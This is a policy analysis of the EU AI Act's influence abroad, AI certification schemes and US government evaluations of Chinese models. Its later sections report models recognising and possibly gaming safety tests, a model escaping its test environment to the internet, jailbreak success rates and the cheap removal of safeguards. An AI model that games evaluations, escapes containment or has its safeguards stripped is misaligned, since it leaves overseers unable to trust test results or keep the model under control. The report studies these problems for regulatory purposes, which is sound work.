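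The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined what almost 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU, with more in the United States than in any other non-EU country, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. This is good evidence that foreign companies pay attention to the Act, but weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because an American company with European customers has to follow the Act in Europe anyway. The article acknowledges that the real test is whether people affected by AI can challenge harmful outcomes, and that some American firms have responded to other EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

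Duties that are easy to meet may spread further. Engler expected most websites to tell every visitor when they are talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice is far easier than building a separate European chatbot. About 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). That is far more than signed the code for models, though many more organisations publish AI content than build models. Similar practices can also develop without EU involvement. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI because the national consumer agency recommended it.

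Researchers could test the code's effect by comparing what signatories and Meta did before and after July 2025, but the companies that signed were probably those whose practices were already closest to the code. Since January 2026, California has also required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so any change after that date can't be attributed to the code alone.

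### Britain's attempt to leave CE marking

Britain, which left the single market at the end of 2020, is the clearest recent case of EU product rules continuing to influence a country after it leaves. In January 2021 the government introduced its own mark, UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed), for goods sold in Great Britain. The requirements were at first nearly identical to the EU's, but the government planned to stop accepting the CE mark after a year. Makers of riskier goods would then have needed a British body to certify products that an EU body had already examined.

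As with India's quality control orders, this fixed cost would have burdened manufacturers with few local sales the most, and the second certificate wouldn't have made any product safer. British exporters gained nothing either, because the EU doesn't accept the UKCA mark and they still needed the CE mark.

The British government moved its deadline for requiring the UKCA mark first to the start of 2023 and then to the end of 2024. In August 2023 it announced that it would accept the CE mark indefinitely for most goods, and in 2024 it put this into law. Britain therefore now accepts products made to EU rules that it no longer votes on. The UKCA mark still exists, but a manufacturer that sells in both markets has little reason to use it.

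This outcome depended on conditions that don't exist for AI. British and European manufacturers had shared the same standards for decades, so staying in the system cost them nothing, while a second mark meant a new expense. The AI Act came after Britain left, and Britain has not copied it. Schwab and colleagues count twelve binding British provisions on general-purpose AI, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on a model's developer. Some EU requirements for AI may still reach Britain through physical goods. If the Commission adds AI rules to its machinery law by August 2028 as planned, CE-marked factory robots built to those rules could enter British workplaces without any decision by Parliament.

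### Copied categories, missing certificates

Other governments have borrowed the AI Act's language much more readily than its procedures. The broadest evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 for provisions on general-purpose AI. They covered the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Of the 382 provisions they found, only 85 (22 per cent) were in binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those 85, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none of their own.

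Provisions on testing and checking AI were common but weak. Of 136 such provisions, 90 provided for self-assessment by companies or agencies, 30 allowed for an independent assessor, and some did both. Only six were binding. Outside South Korea, the governments that followed the EU adopted its category of high-risk systems, but none adopted its separate category of general-purpose models by name.

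The mapping has limits as evidence on certification. It covers general-purpose AI, so it leaves out some rules only for narrower systems such as hiring tools. Schwab and colleagues also based their framework partly on the AI Act, which they acknowledge helps the EU score highest. They did not cover Vietnam or the American states, which the table below includes.

| Jurisdiction | Legal position | EU-style risk category? | Outside certification before sale? |
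|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Yes, "high-impact" AI | Optional |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Yes | Required for listed high-risk systems |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; not yet law | Yes | Not a general requirement |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Yes, in the bill | No |
| Colorado (2024 law) | Start postponed from February to June 2026 | Yes | No |
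| California (2025 law) | In force since January 2026 | No; covers the most capable models | No |

South Korea comes closest to offering a rival to the EU's model. Its law has risk categories and transparency duties like the EU's, but developers of high-impact systems only have to file a risk review with the science ministry, according to an article by Anda Bologa for CEPA, a Washington think tank. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about €21,000, while the AI Act's can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The law comes with tax breaks and research funds for Korean AI companies. Schwab and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether it requires developers to have their models evaluated. Their summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires this, but a later passage says that one article of the Korean law does. Bologa describes outside certification as optional, which fits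 the summary better.

Vietnam is the main exception to the general pattern, having gone further towards European certification. Its law, passed in December 2025, requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into use. The government lists the systems that need an outside certifier, and providers may assess the others themselves. Vietnam could be certifying AI before the EU does.

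Brazil's bill sorts AI by risk and would place duties on developers, but industry pressure has already weakened some of its high-risk provisions. Canada's bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that a new general law was unlikely because the government wanted to help companies commercialise AI. Colorado's 2024 law, like the EU's, focused on high-risk decisions such as hiring and lending, but it relied on companies to do their own impact assessments. State legislators postponed it before it took effect.

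California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of that amount. South Korea also uses 10^26, but adds tests of how advanced the model is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's extra duties but not South Korea's. The 10^26 threshold first appeared in a 2023 US executive order, so on this point South Korea and California followed the US federal government rather than the EU.

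### Four explanations

Before the Act passed, some researchers were confident it would spread. Crum cites a 2022 study by Siegmann and Anderljung that listed many ways the Act could affect companies and laws abroad. Most later writers have been more cautious, though for different reasons.

Engler expected a strong effect on AI in regulated products and on international platforms, and a weak one on most other high-risk systems. He added that even the product rules would not be purely European, because exporters of American medical devices and Japanese robots would help write the standards through international bodies with close ties to the European ones. His prediction about products is untested because the EU's rules for them start in August 2028. What companies have done so far is consistent with his view of the cheap and expensive duties.

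Bologa argues that the Act has few imitators because it is complicated, came before international agreement on how to regulate AI, and makes companies pay for conformity assessment before they earn anything. She exaggerates the last point, since most high-risk systems need no outside auditor. But governments that borrowed the risk categories mostly left out the assessment, as her explanation predicts. She also identifies events that could prove her wrong, such as a serious accident that prompts legislators to look for a ready-made law.

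Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue, in Crum's summary, that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with a method designed for product safety, and that countries that copy it would copy this flaw. Product safety law works best for harms whose frequency and severity a tester can estimate, such as burns from a kettle's handle. But if twenty employers use tools that each put older applicants at a slight disadvantage, every tool may pass its own assessment even though a 58-year-old who applies to all twenty is much less likely to find work. A country that adopted the Act's procedure and considered the problem solved might be worse off than one that enforced its discrimination law well. This danger is smaller while governments copy only the Act's categories, but it applies to Vietnam and to any country that follows its example.

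Crum expects regulators to learn from each other, with no single rule-setter, because nobody yet knows which AI rules work and because the Act mostly prescribes procedures whose content is still open. On this view, the EU should also adopt ideas from elsewhere, and to some extent it has. It took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Korea also appears to have copied selectively, combining European risk categories with an American computing threshold. The weakness of the theory is that almost any outcome short of uniform rules would fit it. Better evidence would be a government changing a requirement because another country's results showed that the new version worked, but such results barely exist yet.

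The four explanations conflict less than they seem to, because each covers a different subject. Engler's applies to companies, Bologa's to certification procedures, Almada and Radu's to the quality of what spreads, and Crum's to how regulators behave. For certification, Bologa's has the most support so far.

### What spreads while the EU waits

The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules removes the mechanism that Bradford described. Until December 2027, a hiring-tool company has no Act-compliant European version to extend to other markets. Spending on compliance inside the EU is still optional, and the comparison between A and S doesn't arise. Some companies will prepare early, but they don't yet face the pressure from European customers and fines that was supposed to push them.

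Foreign legislators can copy the text of the EU AI Act and its list of high-risk uses, but the standards that would specify what an assessor should measure are mostly unfinished, and no authority has a record of enforcing them. This may help explain why other countries have adopted the Act's categories but not its certification requirements, although governments had other reasons to avoid the cost of certification. A country that copies the 2024 text with an early start date would have to judge error rates and data quality before the EU has worked out how to do so.

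The delay has also given opponents in other countries an argument. If Europe considered its own rules unworkable without standards, a Brazilian or Chilean company can reasonably ask why it should go first. Colorado's postponement shows that other legislators had doubts too, but there is no evidence that they took the idea from Brussels. Schwab and colleagues report that two experts expected the Chilean government's bill to go no further in its current form. One said that the bill was closely modelled on the AI Act and that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings.

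The EU seems to be relying less on its market alone to spread its AI rules. In November 2026 Uuk reported that Brussels was considering a global deal on AI after the American midterm elections. Such a deal would need the consent of other governments, which the Brussels effect was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What certification costs a poorer country

Some of the most demanding AI bills come from countries with small AI industries. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, only Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted laws that would require developers to evaluate their systems, assess systemic risk and report incidents. None of these bills had passed by the end of July 2026. The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would also have a regulator accredit AI auditors, which requires the expertise to judge an auditor's competence.

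Much of the cost of such an institution is fixed. If accreditation, test facilities and inspectors cost €5 million a year, that is €500 per system in a country with 10,000 high-risk systems on sale, but €25,000 in a country with 200. If the government recovers the money through fees, many foreign suppliers will skip the smaller market, as Japanese and Korean firms did when India demanded factory inspections. If it uses taxes instead, it has less to spend on services such as clinics and schools. A shortage of experts may be a bigger obstacle than money. Almada expects many countries to lack the technical and legal expertise to apply the Act's rules, even if they want to.

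A poorer country could avoid most of this expense by accepting the CE mark, as Britain does for goods. That suits kettles, which work much the same in any country, but not hiring tools. Under the AI Act's data rules, a developer selling in Europe tests its tool on European applicants, and the better it follows those rules, the more closely it fits the tool to Europe. A Kenyan employer would therefore learn very little from the mark about how the tool treats someone with a Kenyan school certificate.

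Exporters have different interests from the public. A Kenyan software company that sells to European employers must meet the AI Act whatever Kenyan law says. An identical law at home would not lower its costs, but it would impose the same costs on competitors that sell only in Kenya. If 5 of 100 developers export and compliance costs €50,000 each, copying the Act would cost the other 95 a total of €4.75 million. Bradford predicted that exporters would lobby for such laws, and this lobbying could lead a government to adopt one for reasons unrelated to safety. The law may still be worth the extra cost, but only if it prevents at least that much harm to Kenyans.

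Countries with few resources can use the regulators they already have to get AI checked independently. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells the banks it supervises to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Its guidance is not formally law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, the data protection commissioner used existing powers over certifiers to create the most explicit system of independent AI certification that Schwab and colleagues found. The Emirates are rich, but the method costs little because the officials, powers and list of regulated companies already exist. It covers only companies that such a regulator supervises, so it would exclude most employers that buy hiring tools.

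## Early AI assurance schemes and what they certify

An AI assurance scheme tests, audits or labels AI systems or the organisations that make them. Companies can already obtain marks for AI, although the EU's certification rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Most early schemes are voluntary, and the governments behind them usually want to build an industry as well as make AI safer. According to Adra-e's EU-funded *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), fourteen EU member states, including France, Ireland and the Netherlands, had pressed for more self-certification to support an innovation-friendly market. The number of schemes has become a problem. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, found companies unsure which standards to follow and whom to hire to check them.

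### Seven schemes compared

The table describes each scheme as its organisers set it up.

| Scheme and starting year | What is examined | Who examines | Who pays | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A company's procedures | Private certifiers | The company | Reassures corporate customers |
| AI Verify, Singapore (2022) | One AI system | The company itself, or testers it hires | The company, but the software is free | A test report to show customers |
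| UK assurance plan (2025) | At first, the people who assess AI | A professional body, still to be set up | Government start-up funds, then the profession | A new service industry |
| Malta's AI certification (2019) | One AI system | Auditors approved by a state authority | The company | A state-backed mark |
| Dubai AI Seal (2025) | A company's activities and size | A city government agency | The city | Access to city contracts |
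| South Korea's trustworthiness certificate (2023) | One AI system | A telecoms standards association | The company | Preference in some public purchasing |
| LNE certificate, France (2021) | A company's procedures | The national testing laboratory | The company | Independent evidence for customers |

The Dubai seal has the least to do with safety. The city's AI centre sorts companies into six tiers by criteria such as line of business, AI staff and contribution to the economy. None of these criteria concerns how a company's products behave, so a company with a badly biased hiring tool could reach a high tier. When the scheme began, the city announced that its departments would buy AI services only from companies with the seal.

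Singapore's AI Verify is much closer to a safety test, because its software measures properties such as fairness and robustness. A questionnaire covers the company's procedures. AI Verify sets no pass mark, and its makers warn that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers found that ready-made test data seldom suited a particular application, and that they often had to examine the steps inside a system as well as its final answers. The pilot also gave the testing firms customers and experience, which was part of its purpose, but it did not measure whether the 17 systems caused less harm afterwards.

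Britain is the most open about treating AI assurance as an industry. In 2024 its government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the country, valued their contribution to the economy at about £1 billion, and estimated that this could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. Its September 2025 plan set aside £11 million for new assurance methods and proposed to begin by certifying the professionals who assess AI. The government considered standards too immature to certify the quality of the assessments. This restraint is to its credit, since it could have sought quick growth by launching a product mark and leaving the tests for later.

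South Korea's certificate has become more valuable since the country's AI law took effect in January 2026. The law directs public bodies to give priority to certified products when they buy high-impact AI. This creates the kind of demand that the Schwartz Reisman group said certifiers need before they invest. Malta opened its programme in 2019 in the hope of attracting AI developers to the island, but it had no comparable source of demand. Exporters gain little from a small country's mark unless foreign buyers recognise it, and Malta's does not replace any step of the EU's conformity assessment.

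Failures under these schemes seldom become public. Certifiers list the companies that hold a mark but don't normally list those they turned away, and a company that runs AI Verify decides who sees the results. In most cases the applicant also pays the examiner, and both practices encourage certification shopping. No controlled comparison like the Gujarat audit trial appears to exist for any of the seven schemes, so the claim that they make AI safer rests on how plausible their methods are.

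### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 has the best-known certificate holders, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. An article for CEPA describes the standard as AI's first global trust mark. Certification gives wary corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI. Private bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits and issue the certificates, and since 2025 a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those bodies. Britain's accreditation service approved its first certifier under the scheme in January 2026.

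The standard contains 38 controls grouped under nine objectives (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). A company has to assign responsibilities, assess risks, record its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. If a system could seriously affect people, the company also has to assess those effects. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

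Suppose two companies that make hiring tools apply for the certificate. Each company measures every month how often its tool rejects equally qualified men and women, and a manager reviews the figures. One company accepts a gap of 2 percentage points between the rejection rates, and the other accepts 15. Both can earn the certificate, because the auditor checks that a company has a sensible procedure and follows it. An auditor might question the 15-point limit, but the standard doesn't say how large a gap is acceptable.

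The certificate also isn't tied to a particular product version. A company that releases a new model every three months will release twelve during the certificate's three-year term, and the auditor doesn't have to test any of them. The large technology companies have certified only parts of their AI operations, so a customer has to check whether the certificate covers the service it is buying.

Good procedures still matter, because a company is unlikely to find bias if nobody is responsible for measuring it. But the French breast implant case showed that a product can fail badly while its maker holds a certificate for its procedures.

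Colorado's original AI law would have let a company cite its use of ISO/IEC 42001 in its defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, Dhiman notes. In Europe, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A company that wants that presumption for its quality management has to follow the European standard EN 18286 instead. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, which large companies can afford but small ones may not.

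### A trial run with an emotion recognition system

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), researchers in Austria, tried a more demanding method on a real system in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They used a catalogue of detailed questions for assessing a single AI system, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue covers fairness, reliability, transparency, human control, security and data protection, but the researchers had time to examine only the first two.

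Their system came from an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and a film changes with their emotions. The original software was no longer in development, so they rebuilt it, assessed the copy, improved it and assessed it again.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in choosing among four emotions | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
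| Entropy, a measure of uncertainty | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy by sex, race and age | Unknown | Measured |

The first version's accuracy looked tolerable, but its confidence was barely above 25 per cent, the level of a blind guess among four emotions. Its entropy was almost at the four-choice maximum of about 1.39. The original software's documentation reported accuracy but gave no indication of this low confidence. An assessor who read only the documentation would have missed the problem, which is the study's best argument for testing a system as well as auditing its paperwork.

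The fairness questions exposed another gap in the original training data, which had no information about the people pictured. The researchers used another AI program to label the faces by sex, race and age, added a third dataset and trained a larger model. The new version was right for 69.8 per cent of female faces and 66.2 per cent of male faces. Accuracy was nearly 70 per cent for white people and about 62 per cent for African-American people, a difference the researchers considered acceptable.

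For people over 70, accuracy was 45.6 per cent. The researchers could not find more pictures of older people, and they left the fault unfixed because they expected few older people to visit the installation. The system still passed on fairness, although the researchers acknowledge that the fault would need fixing before the system could be certified for other uses. The result shows that a pass depends heavily on what the assessor decides to tolerate.

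The reported improvement is also less certain than it appears. The researchers tested the two versions on different mixtures of pictures, so better software may not explain the whole rise in accuracy. They treat higher confidence as a gain in reliability, but a system that is 79 per cent confident on average and right 68 per cent of the time is overconfident. The catalogue clearly helped the researchers find and repair faults, but it did not provide an independent judgement because they were assessing their own work.

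Autischer and colleagues explain that their result did not establish legal conformity with the AI Act. The harmonised standards that would create a presumption of conformity were not ready, and the Fraunhofer catalogue is neither such a standard nor one of the procedures the Act requires. A commercial provider would also have to meet the Act's organisational requirements. It would need assessment by a notified body rather than self-assessment, because emotion recognition is a biometric use and the standards are missing.

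### An evaluator inside the Commerce Department

The American government has taken a different approach to the most capable models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of what a certifier would have to do, but issues no certificates. CAISI grew out of the US AI Safety Institute and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. NIST has since renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the assessments below appeared under the old name.

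| Chinese model assessed | Capability and cost | Security and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every test, and dearer than a comparable one | The most secure of the three answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common trick, against 8% for American models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind, but cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 tests | Not covered |
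| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to an American model released about six months earlier | No publicly known hijacking attack worked, but it never refused to help develop software exploits |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | On average reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated cyberattack, against 28.5 for the best American models | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

The first row comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared the DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took part in the assessment of Kimi K3.

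To compare models that have taken many tests, CAISI (2026) borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of DeepSeek's model of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

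The estimated lag in months depends on the choice of tests, because it is based on how long ago American models had similar scores. DeepSeek's model matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but one about eight months old on CAISI's tests. Scores differed little in school-level mathematics, where every model scored at least 90 per cent. The differences were largest on tasks that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private programming test on which its model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

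### The technical case for CAISI's work

CAISI took several steps that make its results credible. It chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it included private tasks that no developer could have trained on. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the developer's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without them. An evaluator trying to make Chinese models look weak would have had little reason to use them.

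CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies. In 2025 the Commerce Department announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than a comparable American one, but seven months later CAISI reported that the newest DeepSeek model was usually cheaper. It also judged GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, which anyone can download. UK AISI reached a similar view to CAISI's of GLM-5.2's skill at cyberattacks, putting it four to seven months behind the leading closed models and, on short tasks, level with the same Anthropic model that CAISI had named.

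The comparisons of safeguards are less even. CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it tested the American models with whatever extra filters their developers provide to the public. It acknowledges that the Chinese developers' own online services might give different results. The comparison is fair for a company that runs GLM-5.2 itself without adding filters, but a poor guide for a customer who uses the developer's service.

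### How officials used the results

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the first assessment by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results gave businesses good reason to be careful with the DeepSeek models. But CAISI had tested only one company from one country, so the results could not support a warning about foreign AI in general, which would also cover French and Korean developers.

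Congress has similarly used a real security finding from the centre as part of the case for helping American developers win back customers. In November 2026 a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China cited NIST's finding that a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the most capable freely downloadable model for cyberattacks. The committees' recommendations begin with a chapter on building an American alternative. The committees also found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.

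The two aims can support each other, since a company that stops using a risky model needs a good replacement. They conflict when tests show that a foreign model is both safe and cheap, or that an American one is dangerous.

### One office with several purposes

The centre's official duties make this conflict likely. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists testing for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but also guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. The office that measures the risks of American models is therefore also supposed to argue abroad against rules for them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to another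 department because the Commerce Department's mission of economic growth could clash with safety.

Political control over the centre has been visible in 2026. The White House removed one director in April after four days in the job, and the next resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration implemented a new executive order on AI (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume, partly because, he argued, the research "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem" (Budd 2026). The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in July, so the pause was short or incomplete.

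The reports have also narrowed in scope. The 2025 assessment measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party, and a later one found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about reports that the centre no longer published such findings.

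None of this is evidence that anyone altered a result. The greater danger is selective publication, because outsiders can check the method of a published assessment but can learn little from one that officials withhold. All four assessments in the table compare a Chinese model with American ones. The centre also tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements. According to NIST (2026), the purposes of these agreements include improving products and understanding international AI competition. Requiring the centre to publish every completed assessment, with secret details removed, would do more for its credibility than moving it to another department.

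The centre is also weak. It has about $15 million this year, while its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. The centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the administration's decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models. A draft bill in Congress would raise the centre's budget to as much as $100 million and have it license the private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The centre would then decide who may certify American AI while still having to promote it, much as the aviation regulator once had to both regulate and promote flying.

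### Whether current tests could support a certificate

Tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. One success was enough for the evaluators to conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access. The simulation had no active defenders, so it did not show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

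Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks. If those tasks were a fair sample, its true success rate could still be as high as 7 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), which would be useful to an attacker who can run the model thousands of times. The evaluators called their results preliminary, and they based their estimate of the model's overall skill at cyberattacks on this benchmark alone.

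Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Better instructions, more computing time or better tools can raise a model's score, as the mathematics tests for GLM-5.2 showed. If a certificate requires a model to score *below* some level of dangerous ability, the developer would want a tester with poor tools and little computing time. Unless a regulator fixed the minimum testing effort in advance, developers shopping for certification would seek out incompetent testers as well as lenient ones.

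A more basic problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some Chinese models went in a few months from almost never showing this awareness to nearly the level of their American rivals. DeepSeek V4 Pro's written reasoning, for example, included a remark that the test scenario was probably fictional. Such remarks don't prove that a model changed its behaviour, but if models do behave better when they detect a test, a good result is weak evidence of how they behave in use. A model may pick up this ability in training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise emissions tests.

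For models with downloadable weights, a certificate of safe behaviour could become meaningless within days. The House committees put the cost of removing a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. Even if a certifier correctly reported that the original version refuses dangerous requests, users could run an altered version that doesn't.

Testers can also overlook a category of risk. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet in August 2026 while outside researchers were working with it. The government assessment a month earlier had measured how well the model could attack other computers, but its published results did not cover whether the model would stay inside its test environment.

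An international network of government institutes has published agreed practices for automated tests and a list of open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Shared methods would let one country's laboratory repeat another's test, which mutual recognition requires. They would not settle how much dangerous ability is acceptable, or how well a test score predicts harm.

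Current tests can support a narrow certificate for a frontier model, but a general certificate of safety would need evidence that no evaluator can yet provide. The narrow certificate could state how a named version with named safeguards scored on specific tasks, and how much effort the tester made. It would expire when the developer changed the model. Governments could also require stronger safeguards or delay a release when a model scores high on a dangerous task, since they would need to prove only that the danger exists.
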